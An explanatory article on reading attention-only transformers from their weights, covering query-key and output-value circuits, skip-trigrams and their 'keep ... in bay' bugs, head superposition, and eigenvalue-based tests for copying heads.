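# Reading attention-only transformers from their weights: query-key and output-value circuits

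## What do the query-key and output-value matrices of an attention head do?

Most present-day language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given a stretch of text, a transformer computes a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The scores depend on its weights, large matrices of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Researchers usually study such a network by running it on text and recording what happens inside. Weight-only analysis instead draws conclusions from the weights, without running the network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, tried this at the AI company Anthropic on transformers of at most two layers. They multiplied the weight matrices together into tables that relate words to words, and read some of the models' behaviour off the tables. Their unit of analysis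 was the attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the present one. Each head can be described by two matrices, the query-key matrix and the output-value matrix.

Researchers want evidence from weights because it might cover inputs that nobody has tried. Tests of a language model cover only the inputs somebody tried, and Elhage and colleagues noted that makers and users of large models keep discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, years after training. Watching the inside of a model while it runs has the same limit. The group cautioned that a head's behaviour on one well-known paragraph gives no great confidence about its behaviour in general. As a small example of evidence from weights, Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, computes one number per head from its weights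 and proves that, where the number is zero, the distance between two words has no effect on how strongly the head connects them. The proof holds for any input, at the distances used in the calculation (powers of two, up to the longest text the model accepts). A head with a high number can respond to distance but may still ignore it on a given text.

### From text to logits

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary had about 50,000 entries in the 2021 models. In the algebra, a token is a column t with one number for each vocabulary entry, all zero except for a 1 in the token's own place. The embedding matrix W_E has one column for each token, so the product W_E t picks out that token's column. In most of the 2021 models, that column was a vector of 768 numbers.

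The embedding vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token, turns the final vector into 50,000 logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

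A full transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP layers. Only the attention layers move information between positions. The MLP layers process each position separately, through nonlinear neurons. An attention-only transformer leaves out the MLP layers.

Each attention layer has several heads. The usual description stacks the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, which turns the product into a sum with one term per head. The stacked form runs faster on hardware, but the sum shows that each head in a layer works independently of the others and adds its own output to the residual stream. One can therefore study each head separately.

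### One head, step by step and then regrouped

Take a destination position i, to which the head writes, and a source position j, from which it reads. The source may be any position up to and including i, never a later one. Write x_i and x_j for the residual stream at the two places. The head has four weight matrices, and textbooks describe its work in this order:

1. The head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i for the destination and a key k_j = W_K x_j for each source.
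2. The dot product q_i · k_j is the score of the pair.
3. Softmax turns the scores of all available sources into weights A_ij that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights are the attention pattern.
4. The head computes a value v_j = W_V x_j for each source and averages the values with the attention weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. The output matrix brings the average back to the size of the stream, h_i = W_O r_i, and the head adds h_i to the stream at position i.

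(Standard implementations also divide each score by the square root of the head's dimension. That is a constant, and one can absorb it into W_Q.)

Queries, keys and values are only stopovers in this calculation. Put step 1 into step 2, and step 4 into step 5, and they disappear:

score_ij = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The second line holds because each A_ij is a number and can be moved past a matrix, which leaves two matrix products. The QK matrix, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, takes a destination vector and a source vector and returns a score, which determines where the head reads. The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, takes a source vector and returns the vector that the head moves to the destination. W_QK affects the calculation only through the attention pattern, and W_OV doesn't affect the pattern, so two destinations that attend to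 the same source with the same weight receive the same vector from it.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the query-key and output-value matrices separately. If we run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, normalization aside. In an ordinary run the model is not linear, because the patterns change with the tokens. Each score is computed by multiplying two stream vectors together, softmax exponentiates the scores, and the head multiplies the resulting weights by values that also depend on the tokens.

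A toy head shows the first product in numbers. Let the stream have three dimensions and the head two:

```
W_Q = [1 0 0]     W_K = [0 2 0]     W_QK = [0 2 0]
      [0 1 0]           [1 0 1]            [1 0 1]

[0 0 0]
```

With a destination vector x_i = (1, 2, 0) and a source vector x_j = (3, 1, 1), the query is (1, 2), the key is (2, 4), and the score is 1·2 + 2·4 = 10. Multiplying x_j by W_QK first gives (2, 4, 0), whose dot product with x_i is also 10. W_QK is not symmetric, and it need not be, because how strongly one token attends to another does not determine how strongly the second attends to the first.

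### Why the products and not the factors

We learn no more about the head from its four original matrices than from their two products, because the factors contain an arbitrary choice that the products remove. Suppose R is any invertible matrix of the head's dimension, and R^-T is the inverse of its transpose. If we replace W_Q with R W_Q and W_K with R^-T W_K, the new product is W_Q^T R^T R^-T W_K. The two middle matrices cancel, so W_QK is unchanged, as is every score on every input.

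In the toy head, suppose R adds twice the query's second coordinate to its first. Then R^-T subtracts twice the key's first coordinate from its second. The query (1, 2) becomes (5, 2), the key (2, 4) becomes (2, 0), and the score is still 5·2 + 2·0 = 10. The key's second coordinate is 4 in one version of the head and 0 in another that computes the same function, so a researcher who gave that coordinate a meaning would be describing an accident of training. The value side has the same freedom, because replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N^-1 leaves the head's function unchanged for any invertible N.

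Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a quantity changes when one rewrites the parameters without changing the function, it is a property of the parameterization, not the model. The lengths of query vectors and the angles between them are such quantities, since a suitable R can stretch the query space in any direction. Rewriting the parameters with R doesn't change the residual stream, so it is no objection to measurements there.

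Under mild conditions, the two products leave nothing out for a single attention layer. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that two such layers agree on every input exactly when inserting invertible matrices in this way and reordering the heads turns one layer into the other. The theorem requires that the products have the highest rank their factors permit, and that no two heads in a layer share the same QK matrix. Randomly initialised weights practically always meet both conditions. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) extends the result, for small changes around a given set of weights, to grouped-query attention, a common memory-saving design in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. In that design, all the heads in a group must use the same R.

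How a model encodes word order matters more. Many recent models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position in the text. This inserts a rotation between W_Q^T and W_K that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so most choices of R no longer cancel. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that in these models R can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates. For a 64-dimensional head, this leaves R with 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. Each head with rotary encoding also has a separate QK matrix for each distance, but its OV matrix is unaffected.

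Even in the simpler models, multiplying out the factors leaves some arbitrariness, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary too. Rotating the whole 768-dimensional space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, gives the same model. The entry in row 5, column 212 of W_QK therefore has no more meaning than a coordinate of a key. Tokens, however, are fixed and have names, so Elhage and colleagues continue the multiplication until it reaches tokens at both ends. The QK circuit, W_E^T W_QK W_E, has an entry for each pair of a destination token and a source token, which scores how much the destination attends to the source. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, has an entry for each pair of a source token and an output token, which gives the effect of attending to the source on the output token's logit. In a model with one attention layer, the two circuits together yield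 three-token patterns called skip-trigrams.

### The models of 2021

The models had zero, one or two layers and processed up to 2,048 tokens at a time. A typical layer had 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, for a total of 768, the width of the residual stream. One larger model had 32 heads per layer, with 128 dimensions each. The sizes for a typical head are:

| Object | Shape | Entries |
|---|---|---|
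| W_V | 64 × 768 | 49,152 |
| W_O | 768 × 64 | 49,152 |
| W_OV | 768 × 768 | 589,824 |
| OV circuit | about 50,000 × 50,000 | about 2.5 billion |

Multiplying W_V and W_O into the larger matrix W_OV adds no information. W_V reduces a vector of 768 numbers to 64, and W_O cannot restore what is lost. W_OV therefore has rank at most 64, which means it responds to at most 64 independent directions in the stream and its output stays within a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Two heads can therefore use separate parts of the stream and never interact. W_QK and both circuits also have rank at most 64, however many entries they have.

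W_O and W_V hold 98,304 numbers between them, but 4,096 of those degrees of freedom are redundant, because any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them without changing their product. The rest of the circuit comes from the embedding and unembedding matrices, which all heads share. The multiplied-out matrices are for reading the weights, and nobody would run a model with them. Elhage and colleagues call doing so "horribly inefficient", since applying W_OV to a vector takes six times as many multiplications as applying W_V and then W_O.

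The equations also leave out layer normalization and biases. Layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer, was present in the models. Biases are constants that a layer adds after a matrix multiplication. One can fold them into the weights by giving the stream an extra dimension that always equals one, and in attention-only models they mostly shift the logits by a fixed amount. The paper classes both omissions as "more superficial" changes, made for clarity.

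Many transformers add a vector for each position to the stream at the start. The 2021 models added it only to the input of W_Q and W_K, so the values did not directly encode position, and W_OV could act on tokens alone. The scores still depended on position. If p_i and p_j are the position vectors, the score is (x_i + p_i)^T W_QK (x_j + p_j), which expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The QK circuit contains only the token-with-token term. A head that always attends to the previous position can do so through the position-with-position term, so its token table may not show this behavior.

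Elhage and colleagues describe one of their simplifications, removing the MLP layers, as "very substantive". They did this partly because attention heads posed problems that earlier work on image networks had not encountered, and they wanted to study those problems in isolation. They had also had much less success understanding MLP layers, and they called this gap a major weakness of their work.

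## What can be read from the weights of a model with no attention layer or one?

### No attention layer: a table of bigrams

The smallest of the 2021 models has no attention layer. It embeds the current token and unembeds the result, so its logits are W_U W_E t. No information moves between positions, so the prediction depends only on the current token. The whole model is therefore equivalent to the table W_U W_E, which has a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token.

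Training pushes the table towards bigram statistics, which measure how often one token directly follows another. The model's prediction depends only on the present token a, so the best it can do is give each next token b its probability P(b|a) in the training text. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the logit for b should be log P(b|a), plus any constant shared by the whole column. If "Obama" follows "Barack" 90% of the time and two other tokens follow it 5% of the time each, the logarithms are −0.11, −3.00 and −3.00. Adding 3.00 to each gives logits of 2.89, 0 and 0, which produce the same probabilities.

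The model can only approximate these values because W_U W_E has rank at most 768. All 50,000 columns are weighted sums of the same 768 vectors, and real bigram statistics need not fit that pattern. Elhage and colleagues note a parallel with Levy and Goldberg's 2014 observation that many early word embeddings amount to factorizations of a table of log-likelihoods.

W_U should not be the inverse of W_E, despite the name "unembedding". If it were, their product would be the identity matrix and every token would predict itself, so the model would predict "Barack" after "Barack". An exact inverse is also impossible at these sizes, because the product would need rank 50,000. Some other language models save memory by using the transpose of W_E as W_U. This makes W_U W_E symmetric, so it gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama", and the rest of the network has to make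 the two logits differ.

### One attention layer: expanding the product

A one-layer model places its attention heads between the embedding and the unembedding. For the token t_i at position i, the calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding gives x_i = W_E t_i.
2. The attention layer adds the output of every head, which gives x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h x_j. Here h runs over the heads and j over the positions up to i.
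3. The unembedding multiplies this sum by W_U.

Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so W_U can multiply each term separately. Replacing every x with W_E t then gives

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

This rewriting, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from input to output. The first term is the direct path. Each other term passes through one head and combines that head's attention pattern with its OV circuit. The expansion of a model with 12 heads therefore has 13 terms. No term passes through two heads, because all the heads are in the same layer and none receives another's output as input.

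The direct path has the same formula as in the zero-layer model, but its contents differ. A head can attend to the present position and predict the next token from it, which adds another bigram table, so the direct path only has to supply what the heads leave out. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often holds pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

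If we hold the attention weights A^h_ij fixed, as in the thought experiment with recorded attention patterns, the logits are a weighted sum of table columns, and we can calculate by hand how changing a token affects them. Suppose that in the text "please keep in", a head at "in" gives weight 0.8 to "keep" and 0.2 to "please". If the OV entries for the output "mind" are +2 for "keep" and +0.5 for "please", the head adds 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 to the logit of "mind". Replacing "please" with a token whose entry is +1 would raise this to 1.8. In an ordinary run, the replacement would also change the attention weights.

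Layer normalization is easy to handle at the input to a single attention layer. That input consists only of token embeddings, so Elhage and colleagues normalized each column of W_E once before computing their skip-trigrams.

### Two table entries make a skip-trigram

If the QK entry for destination token B and source token A is large, and the OV entry for source token A and output token C is also large, then an earlier A makes C more likely to follow B. This pattern is the skip-trigram "A ... B C", and the size of its effect is the attention weight times the OV entry.

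Elhage and colleagues looked for skip-trigrams by picking a source token and listing the destination tokens with the largest QK entries and the output tokens with the largest OV entries. A set of outside notes, *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, goes through one row of the published table, where the source is "perfect". The destinations "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" attend to it strongly. Attending to it mostly raises the logit of "perfect" itself, with smaller increases for "super", "absolute" and "pure". So if "perfect" has already appeared in a text, the model is more likely to predict it again after "looks".

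Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for this kind of copying. In one model, a test based on eigenvalues classified 10 of the 12 heads as copying heads. The OV circuit raises the logit of the attended token and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. The QK circuit restricts attention to tokens that could plausibly come next, so the model repeats "perfect" after "looks" but not after just any token. Elhage and colleagues regard this as a primitive form of in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt its predictions to the preceding text.

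Some of the other examples depend on the conventions of a file format or on the way the tokenizer cuts words:

| Source | Destination | Output | What the pattern does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lambda` | `$\` | `lambda` | repeats a Greek letter's name in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| `nbsp` | `>&` | `nbsp` | repeats the HTML code for a non-breaking space |
| " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" | completes a name that the tokenizer has split |
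| "Israel" | "K" | "nes" | begins to spell "Knesset", Israel's parliament |

The "Ralph" pattern exists because tokenizers usually attach a space to the front of a word, so " Ralph" is a single token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the tokenizer splits the name into "R" and "alph". Some heads appeared to specialize partly in such cases. At "R", they attend to an earlier " Ralph" and make "alph" a more likely next token. This resembles an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, but a single layer is enough here only because the earlier name is one token.

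The "Knesset" pattern is not copying, since "nes" does not have to appear earlier in the text. Reading the tables can also require outside knowledge. "Israel ... K" and "nes" look unrelated to anyone who has not heard of the Knesset, and Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling combinations into a search engine to see how it completes them.

The size of a QK entry means little when we compare different destinations, because softmax compares only the sources available to one destination. Adding the same number to all of a destination's scores leaves its attention unchanged. For example, in a text with three tokens, if the scores for the destination "in" are 5 for "keep" and 0 for the other two, "keep" gets about 99% of the attention. If the score for "keep" is also 5 for the destination "at", but the other two scores are 5 as well, "keep" gets only a third. Elhage and colleagues found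 no clearly right way to normalize the scores across destinations.

### Heads that attend by position

A few heads in the one-layer models attend mainly based on position. One published example attends to the current token or the previous one, largely regardless of what the tokens are. To find this preference in the weights, we have to multiply W_QK by the position vectors instead of the token embeddings.

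A head can pick out the previous position because the position vectors are built from sines and cosines. Take one pair of coordinates, p_j = (cos ωj, sin ωj). Moving one position forward turns this vector through the angle ω. If W_QK applies the same turn to the source's vector, the score between positions i and j is

p_i^T R p_j = cos(ω(i − j − 1))

where R is the rotation through ω. The score is highest when j = i − 1. With ω equal to 30 degrees, the previous position scores 1, and its two neighbours score 0.87. If the weights multiply all these scores by 20, the previous position receives about 15 times as much attention as either neighbour. A single pair of coordinates repeats its scores every 12 positions, but other pairs with different angles can break the tie.

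If a head always reads the previous position, its OV circuit alone gives its effect. The three tokens of the skip-trigram are then adjacent, and the OV table shows how each token changes the prediction for the token two places later. The token in between does not affect what the head adds.

### "Keep in bay" and "keep at mind"

Two separate tables cannot represent every set of three-token patterns. English has the phrases "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", as in "keep the cost in mind" and "keep the wolves at bay". Suppose one head handles both. At "in" and at "at" it attends to "keep" with weight 0.8, and the OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and to "bay" are both +2. The head then adds the following to the logits:

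```
            mind    bay
after in    1.6     1.6
after at    1.6     1.6
```

The model has also become more likely to write "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", by as much as for the real phrases "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Elhage and colleagues call such errors bugs and often found them in the expanded weights.

Changing the numbers doesn't help, because for a fixed source token the table of effects is the outer product of a list of attention weights and a list of OV entries. If the attention weights are a_in and a_at and the OV entries are o_mind and o_bay, the two real phrases gain a_in·o_mind and a_at·o_bay, and the two false ones gain a_in·o_bay and a_at·o_mind. The product of the two real gains therefore equals the product of the two false gains. If both real phrases gain 1.6, the false gains must multiply to 2.56. Halving the attention at "at" and doubling the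 entry for "bay" keeps both real gains at 1.6 and reduces "at mind" from 1.6 to 0.8, but it raises "in bay" to 3.2.

This happens because the head moves the same vector from "keep" to both "in" and "at", scaled in each case by the attention weight.

The bug's effect on predictions depends on the direct path. Raising a token's logit by 1.6 multiplies its odds by about five, relative to tokens whose logits have not changed. Suppose the rest of the model gives "mind" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "in", and "bay" 1 in 100,000. With "keep" earlier in the text, the probabilities rise to about 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000. The false phrase "in bay" gains by the same factor as "in mind" but remains a hundred times less likely because of the bigram statistics. The bug does more harm when both outputs are plausible after both destinations. The direct path can't correct it then, because it has no access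 to the earlier "keep", and any penalty it put on "in bay" would apply in every text.

Elhage and colleagues expected the arrangement to help the model overall, but they did not measure how much such bugs reduce prediction accuracy. They valued the finding as an early case in which a failure that would look baffling from outside could be explained from the weights. Deciding which patterns are failures still took knowledge of English, because the tables list "keep ... in bay" in the same way as any other skip-trigram.

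### Several heads can share one effect

With two heads, the model can get both phrases right. One head attends from "in" to "keep" and raises only "mind", and the other attends from "at" to "keep" and raises only "bay". Each head contributes an outer product, and the sum of the two can be zero for the wrong pairs, "in" with "bay" and "at" with "mind". But a model with 12 heads has too few heads to use a separate one for every phrase that begins with "keep", let alone for phrases that begin with other words.

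Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes, describes how small one-layer models handled a shortage of heads. The training sequences were random, except that certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. These skip-trigrams shared a source token, and the correct output depended on the destination, as with "mind" and "bay". When there were more such patterns than heads, the trained models spread each pattern over at least two heads. The researchers described this as superposition, by analogy with how networks use overlapping directions to store more features than a vector has dimensions. They cautioned against studying a single head in isolation because the part of a pattern it holds can be misleading.

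Two months later, members of the same team reported a simpler explanation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). They worked out how two heads can handle a large number of these conflicting patterns without error. Applied to the two phrases, the method works like this:

- The first head always attends to the present token. At "in" it adds, say, 4 to the logit of "mind", and at "at" it adds 4 to "bay".
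- The second head attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and otherwise to the present token. When it attends to "keep" it adds nothing. When it attends to the present token it subtracts what the first head added.

The two heads cancel unless "keep" is present, in which case the second head attends elsewhere and the correct output retains its gain of 4. The method avoids the limit on outer products because the information about the output comes from the current token, and "keep" only determines whether the heads cancel.

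Neither head has a useful OV entry from "keep" to "mind", so a search for the largest entries in the "keep" column would miss the phrase, although the model predicts it correctly. The pattern depends on tokens competing for the second head's attention, and a list of separate skip-trigrams does not include this competition. In trained models the heads' roles were also less distinct, with each head handling a share of the patterns. After this, the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best name for what they had found.

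Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) supported the idea with a different experiment. Data was generated from five artificial heads, and a model was trained to compress them into two, using the same mixing matrix for the attention patterns and the OV weights. The five heads formed a geometric arrangement within the two, much like those known from features in superposition, provided that the OV weights were sparse. This shows that heads can be blended this way when the design forces some blending, but it is weaker evidence about what language models do. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, was still reporting preliminary attempts to deal with the problem.

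The weights of different heads can substitute for one another. Suppose two heads both attend to the same source with weight 0.5 and together add 2 to a logit. Their OV entries could be +4 and 0, +2 and +2, or +7 and −3. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a regression with correlated variables, where a variable may get a coefficient of zero because another already accounts for its effect. Since the output depends only on the sum over all paths, a zero in one head's table doesn't show that the connection is unused, and a large entry may be offsetting another head.

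### Where the tables come from

The tables describe a trained model but do not explain why training produced these entries and not others. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive the weights of an attention-based model early in training from statistics of the training text. They start from weights at or near zero, where the model gives every token the same probability. The first update to the output matrix is then proportional to the difference between what follows each token in the text and a uniform guess. For a present token i, a next token j and a vocabulary of size V, it is

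B_ij = P(i) · (P(j|i) − 1/V)

The bigram mapping differs from the log-likelihoods that are best for a zero-layer model because it uses plain probabilities and multiplies them by the frequency of the current token. Rare tokens such as "Barack" therefore begin with small entries, even when the token that follows them is easy to predict.

The remaining two mappings are interchangeability and context. The first, B^T B, links tokens that tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, it links "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared". The second links each token with tokens that tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text, such as "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "boat".

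To a first approximation, all the weight matrices are combinations of these mappings. The direct path carries the bigram mapping. The path through attention combines the context and interchangeability mappings, so attending to "pond" raises the logits of "fish" and of words that occur in the same places as "fish". The query-key matrix gives a high score to a source token that helps predict what follows the destination token. The output matrix grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the value matrix with the square of the number of steps, and the query-key matrix with roughly the fourth power. The rates differ because each matrix receives little gradient until the ones after it have moved away from zero.

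The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Every token has a dimension of its own in the residual stream, so there is no embedding matrix that squeezes 50,000 tokens into 768 dimensions.
- The model has no MLP layers, and each layer has a single query-key matrix.
- The weights start at zero or at very small random values.
- Each update uses the whole training set, with a constant learning rate.
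- Training has only just begun.

The last assumption is very restrictive. For a three-layer model, 200-token sequences and a learning rate of 0.005, the bound in the paper's main text covers only five training steps.

In experiments the agreement lasted much longer. Im and colleagues trained such a three-layer model on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, and compared its weights with the predicted ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At a rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. The model had clearly learned something by then, since its loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35.

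The paper also tests Pythia-1.4B, a full language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Because the model has MLP layers, the token tables can't be read directly from its weights, so the paper runs each token through the model to get comparable quantities. Early in training, these matched the predictions closely, except for the attention weights of the first layer. The match weakened later, starting with the earlier layers. The three mappings therefore describe the tables well early in training, but less well in a fully trained model.

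### Is a one-layer model "fully understood"?

Elhage and colleagues asked whether they "fully understand" the one-layer model, and answered that it depends on what the phrase means. They wrote that they understood the model as one might understand a giant linear regression from its weights, or a large database from knowing what it means to query it. In their view, no algorithmic mystery remained, and every parameter had a meaning in terms of tokens. But they could not hold the model in their heads. They compared it to a compressed version of the Chinese room, and said that expanding it had left them with "a giant pile of cards". The Chinese room is the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules.

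A typical one-layer model has about 79 million weights in its matrices. Expanding it into a direct path and two circuits for each of 12 heads produces 25 tables of 2.5 billion entries each, or more than 60 billion numbers. Anyone can look up the effect of "keep" on "mind" in a given head, but describing the head in general requires some way to summarize the other entries.

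## How can a matrix with billions of entries be summarised?

Elhage and colleagues found their skip-trigrams by searching the QK and OV tables for the largest entries. This finds striking patterns, but the hundred largest entries are only one in 25 million, and even a table of random numbers has extreme entries. It also makes it possible to pick examples selectively. For their published examples, Elhage and colleagues chose source tokens that showed something interesting and used an ellipsis wherever they skipped an entry. They also published unselected lists of the largest entries for several models, which readers can compare with the chosen examples, though these lists still leave out the rest of each table.

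A shorter description probably exists. Each table has rank at most 64, so its 2.5 billion entries follow from far fewer numbers. Most heads also copy tokens, and copying has a simple mathematical form, since a copied token raises its own logit. The group tried to summarise copying in a single statistic.

### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. The columns of the OV circuit W_U W_OV W_E correspond to source tokens and its rows to output tokens. Both cover the same vocabulary, so the matrix is square and we can look for its eigenvectors. If λ is a positive real number, attending to the combination of tokens in v raises the logits of that same combination.

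Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they describe two groups of tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has four words, and attending to any of them raises the words of the same gender by 1 and lowers the others by 1:

```
            source
         he  him  she  her
he        1    1   -1   -1
him       1    1   -1   -1
she      -1   -1    1    1
her      -1   -1    1    1
```

The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 4, and the other eigenvalues are zero. This head copies gender without copying any particular word. In models slightly larger than those in the paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words.

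A negative eigenvalue means a combination of tokens lowers its own logits. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which come in pairs. If token A raises only B's logit, B raises only C's, and C raises only A's, the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i, which add up to zero.

We can get one number per head by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their magnitudes. The score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and 0 for the three-token cycle. The definition doesn't include a threshold for counting a head as a copying head, so we have to choose one. *An induction head in disguise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a search for copying heads that computes the eigenvalues of every head's OV circuit in a model with four heads per layer.

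Chance alone would rarely produce a high score. Elhage and colleagues used Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, as a baseline. The eigenvalues of these matrices are spread symmetrically around zero, and many are complex. For a 64 × 64 Ginibre matrix, the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The theory doesn't strictly apply to an OV circuit, which is a product of several matrices, but they found that randomly initialised weights gave a similar distribution of eigenvalues.

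Many heads in the trained one-layer model had mostly positive eigenvalues, so the test classified 10 of the 12 as copying heads. Reading the expanded tables gave the same impression. The baseline makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that copying is the main thing these heads do. The three-token cycle also shows that a matrix can have a perfectly regular pattern and still score near zero. Elhage and colleagues later used the same statistic on induction heads.

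### Replacing the table with a 64 × 64 matrix

Nobody has to build the full table to find its eigenvalues. Split the OV circuit into two factors:

- A = W_U W_O, with 50,000 rows and 64 columns
- B = W_V W_E, with 64 rows and 50,000 columns

The OV circuit AB has the same nonzero eigenvalues as BA, a 64 × 64 matrix with only 4,096 entries. To see why, suppose ABv = λv, with λ and v both nonzero. Multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv). The vector Bv can't be zero, because then ABv would be zero too. So λ is also an eigenvalue of BA, and the same argument works in the other direction. The other eigenvalues of AB, at least 49,936 of them, are all zero.

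A small case shows the swap in numbers. Let A be the column (3, 1) and B the row (1, 2):

```
AB = [3 6]      BA = 1·3 + 2·1 = 5
     [1 2]
```

The eigenvalues of AB are 5 and 0, and the only eigenvalue of BA is 5.

BA expands to W_V (W_E W_U) W_O. The matrix in brackets is 768 × 768 and the same for every head, so it needs to be calculated only once for the whole model. According to Elhage and colleagues, choosing the right algorithm for such matrices often turns a very slow calculation on a graphics processor into an instant one on an ordinary processor.

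The swap doesn't work for every summary of a matrix. The Frobenius norm, which measures a matrix's overall size, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is √50, or about 7.07, for AB but 5 for BA. Elhage and colleagues' software mistakenly used the swap for this norm, and they had to correct a diagram of the connections between heads in a two-layer model.

### Positive eigenvalues without copying

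A table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of a token that the head attends to. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV circuit:

```
              source
           token 1  token 2
token 1       4        3
token 2      -2       -1
```

The eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. Yet attending to either token raises token 1's logit relative to token 2's, and attending to token 2 lowers token 2's logit by 1 while raising token 1's by 3.

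The eigenvectors are (3, −2) for the eigenvalue 2 and (1, −1) for the eigenvalue 1. They point in almost the same direction, about 11 degrees apart. To write token 2 in terms of them, we have to subtract one long vector from another:

(0, 1) = (3, −2) − 3·(1, −1)

The matrix doubles the first part and leaves the second unchanged:

2·(3, −2) − 3·(1, −1) = (3, −1)

Before the multiplication, the two parts contributed −2 and +3 to the second coordinate, for a total of +1. The multiplication doubles the first part and leaves the second unchanged, so the contributions become −4 and +3, for a total of −1. The coordinate changes sign even though both eigenvalues, 2 and 1, are positive, because the two parts are scaled by different amounts.

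If the eigenvectors u_k were perpendicular and of length one, the effect of token t on its own logit would be Σ_k λ_k (u_k · t)². Each term is an eigenvalue times a square, so positive eigenvalues could not lower the token's own logit. But nothing in training makes the eigenvectors of an OV circuit perpendicular.

Positive eigenvalues do guarantee copying on average. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the effect of one token on itself. In the example, the eigenvalues 2 and 1 have the same sum as the diagonal entries 4 and −1. Elhage and colleagues therefore treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof.

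### Measuring copying token by token

We can also read the diagonal and count how many tokens raise their own logits. In the one-layer models, the diagonal entries were mostly positive. But a token with a positive entry may raise other tokens' logits more than its own. If attending to either of two tokens raises its own logit by 1 and the other's by 5, both diagonal entries are positive, although the head mainly swaps the tokens. A source token that adds 3 to every logit also has a positive diagonal entry, but it doesn't change the probabilities after softmax. Subtracting each column's average before reading the diagonal removes such shared increases.

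The trace sums the diagonal into one number, and we can compute it from the 64 × 64 matrix. However, a few large entries can dominate it. If one token raises its own logit by 10 and three others each lower theirs by 1, the trace is 7, although most of the tokens do the opposite of copying.

The top-1 rate is the share of source tokens that raise their own logit more than any other. It is unaffected by increases shared by all outputs, and it would reveal the head that swaps tokens. A top-5 rate also allows for near-duplicates, such as the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. Neither rate measures the size of the lead, so a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one. Both can also miss heads that copy gender or tense, because those heads raise a whole group of words together.

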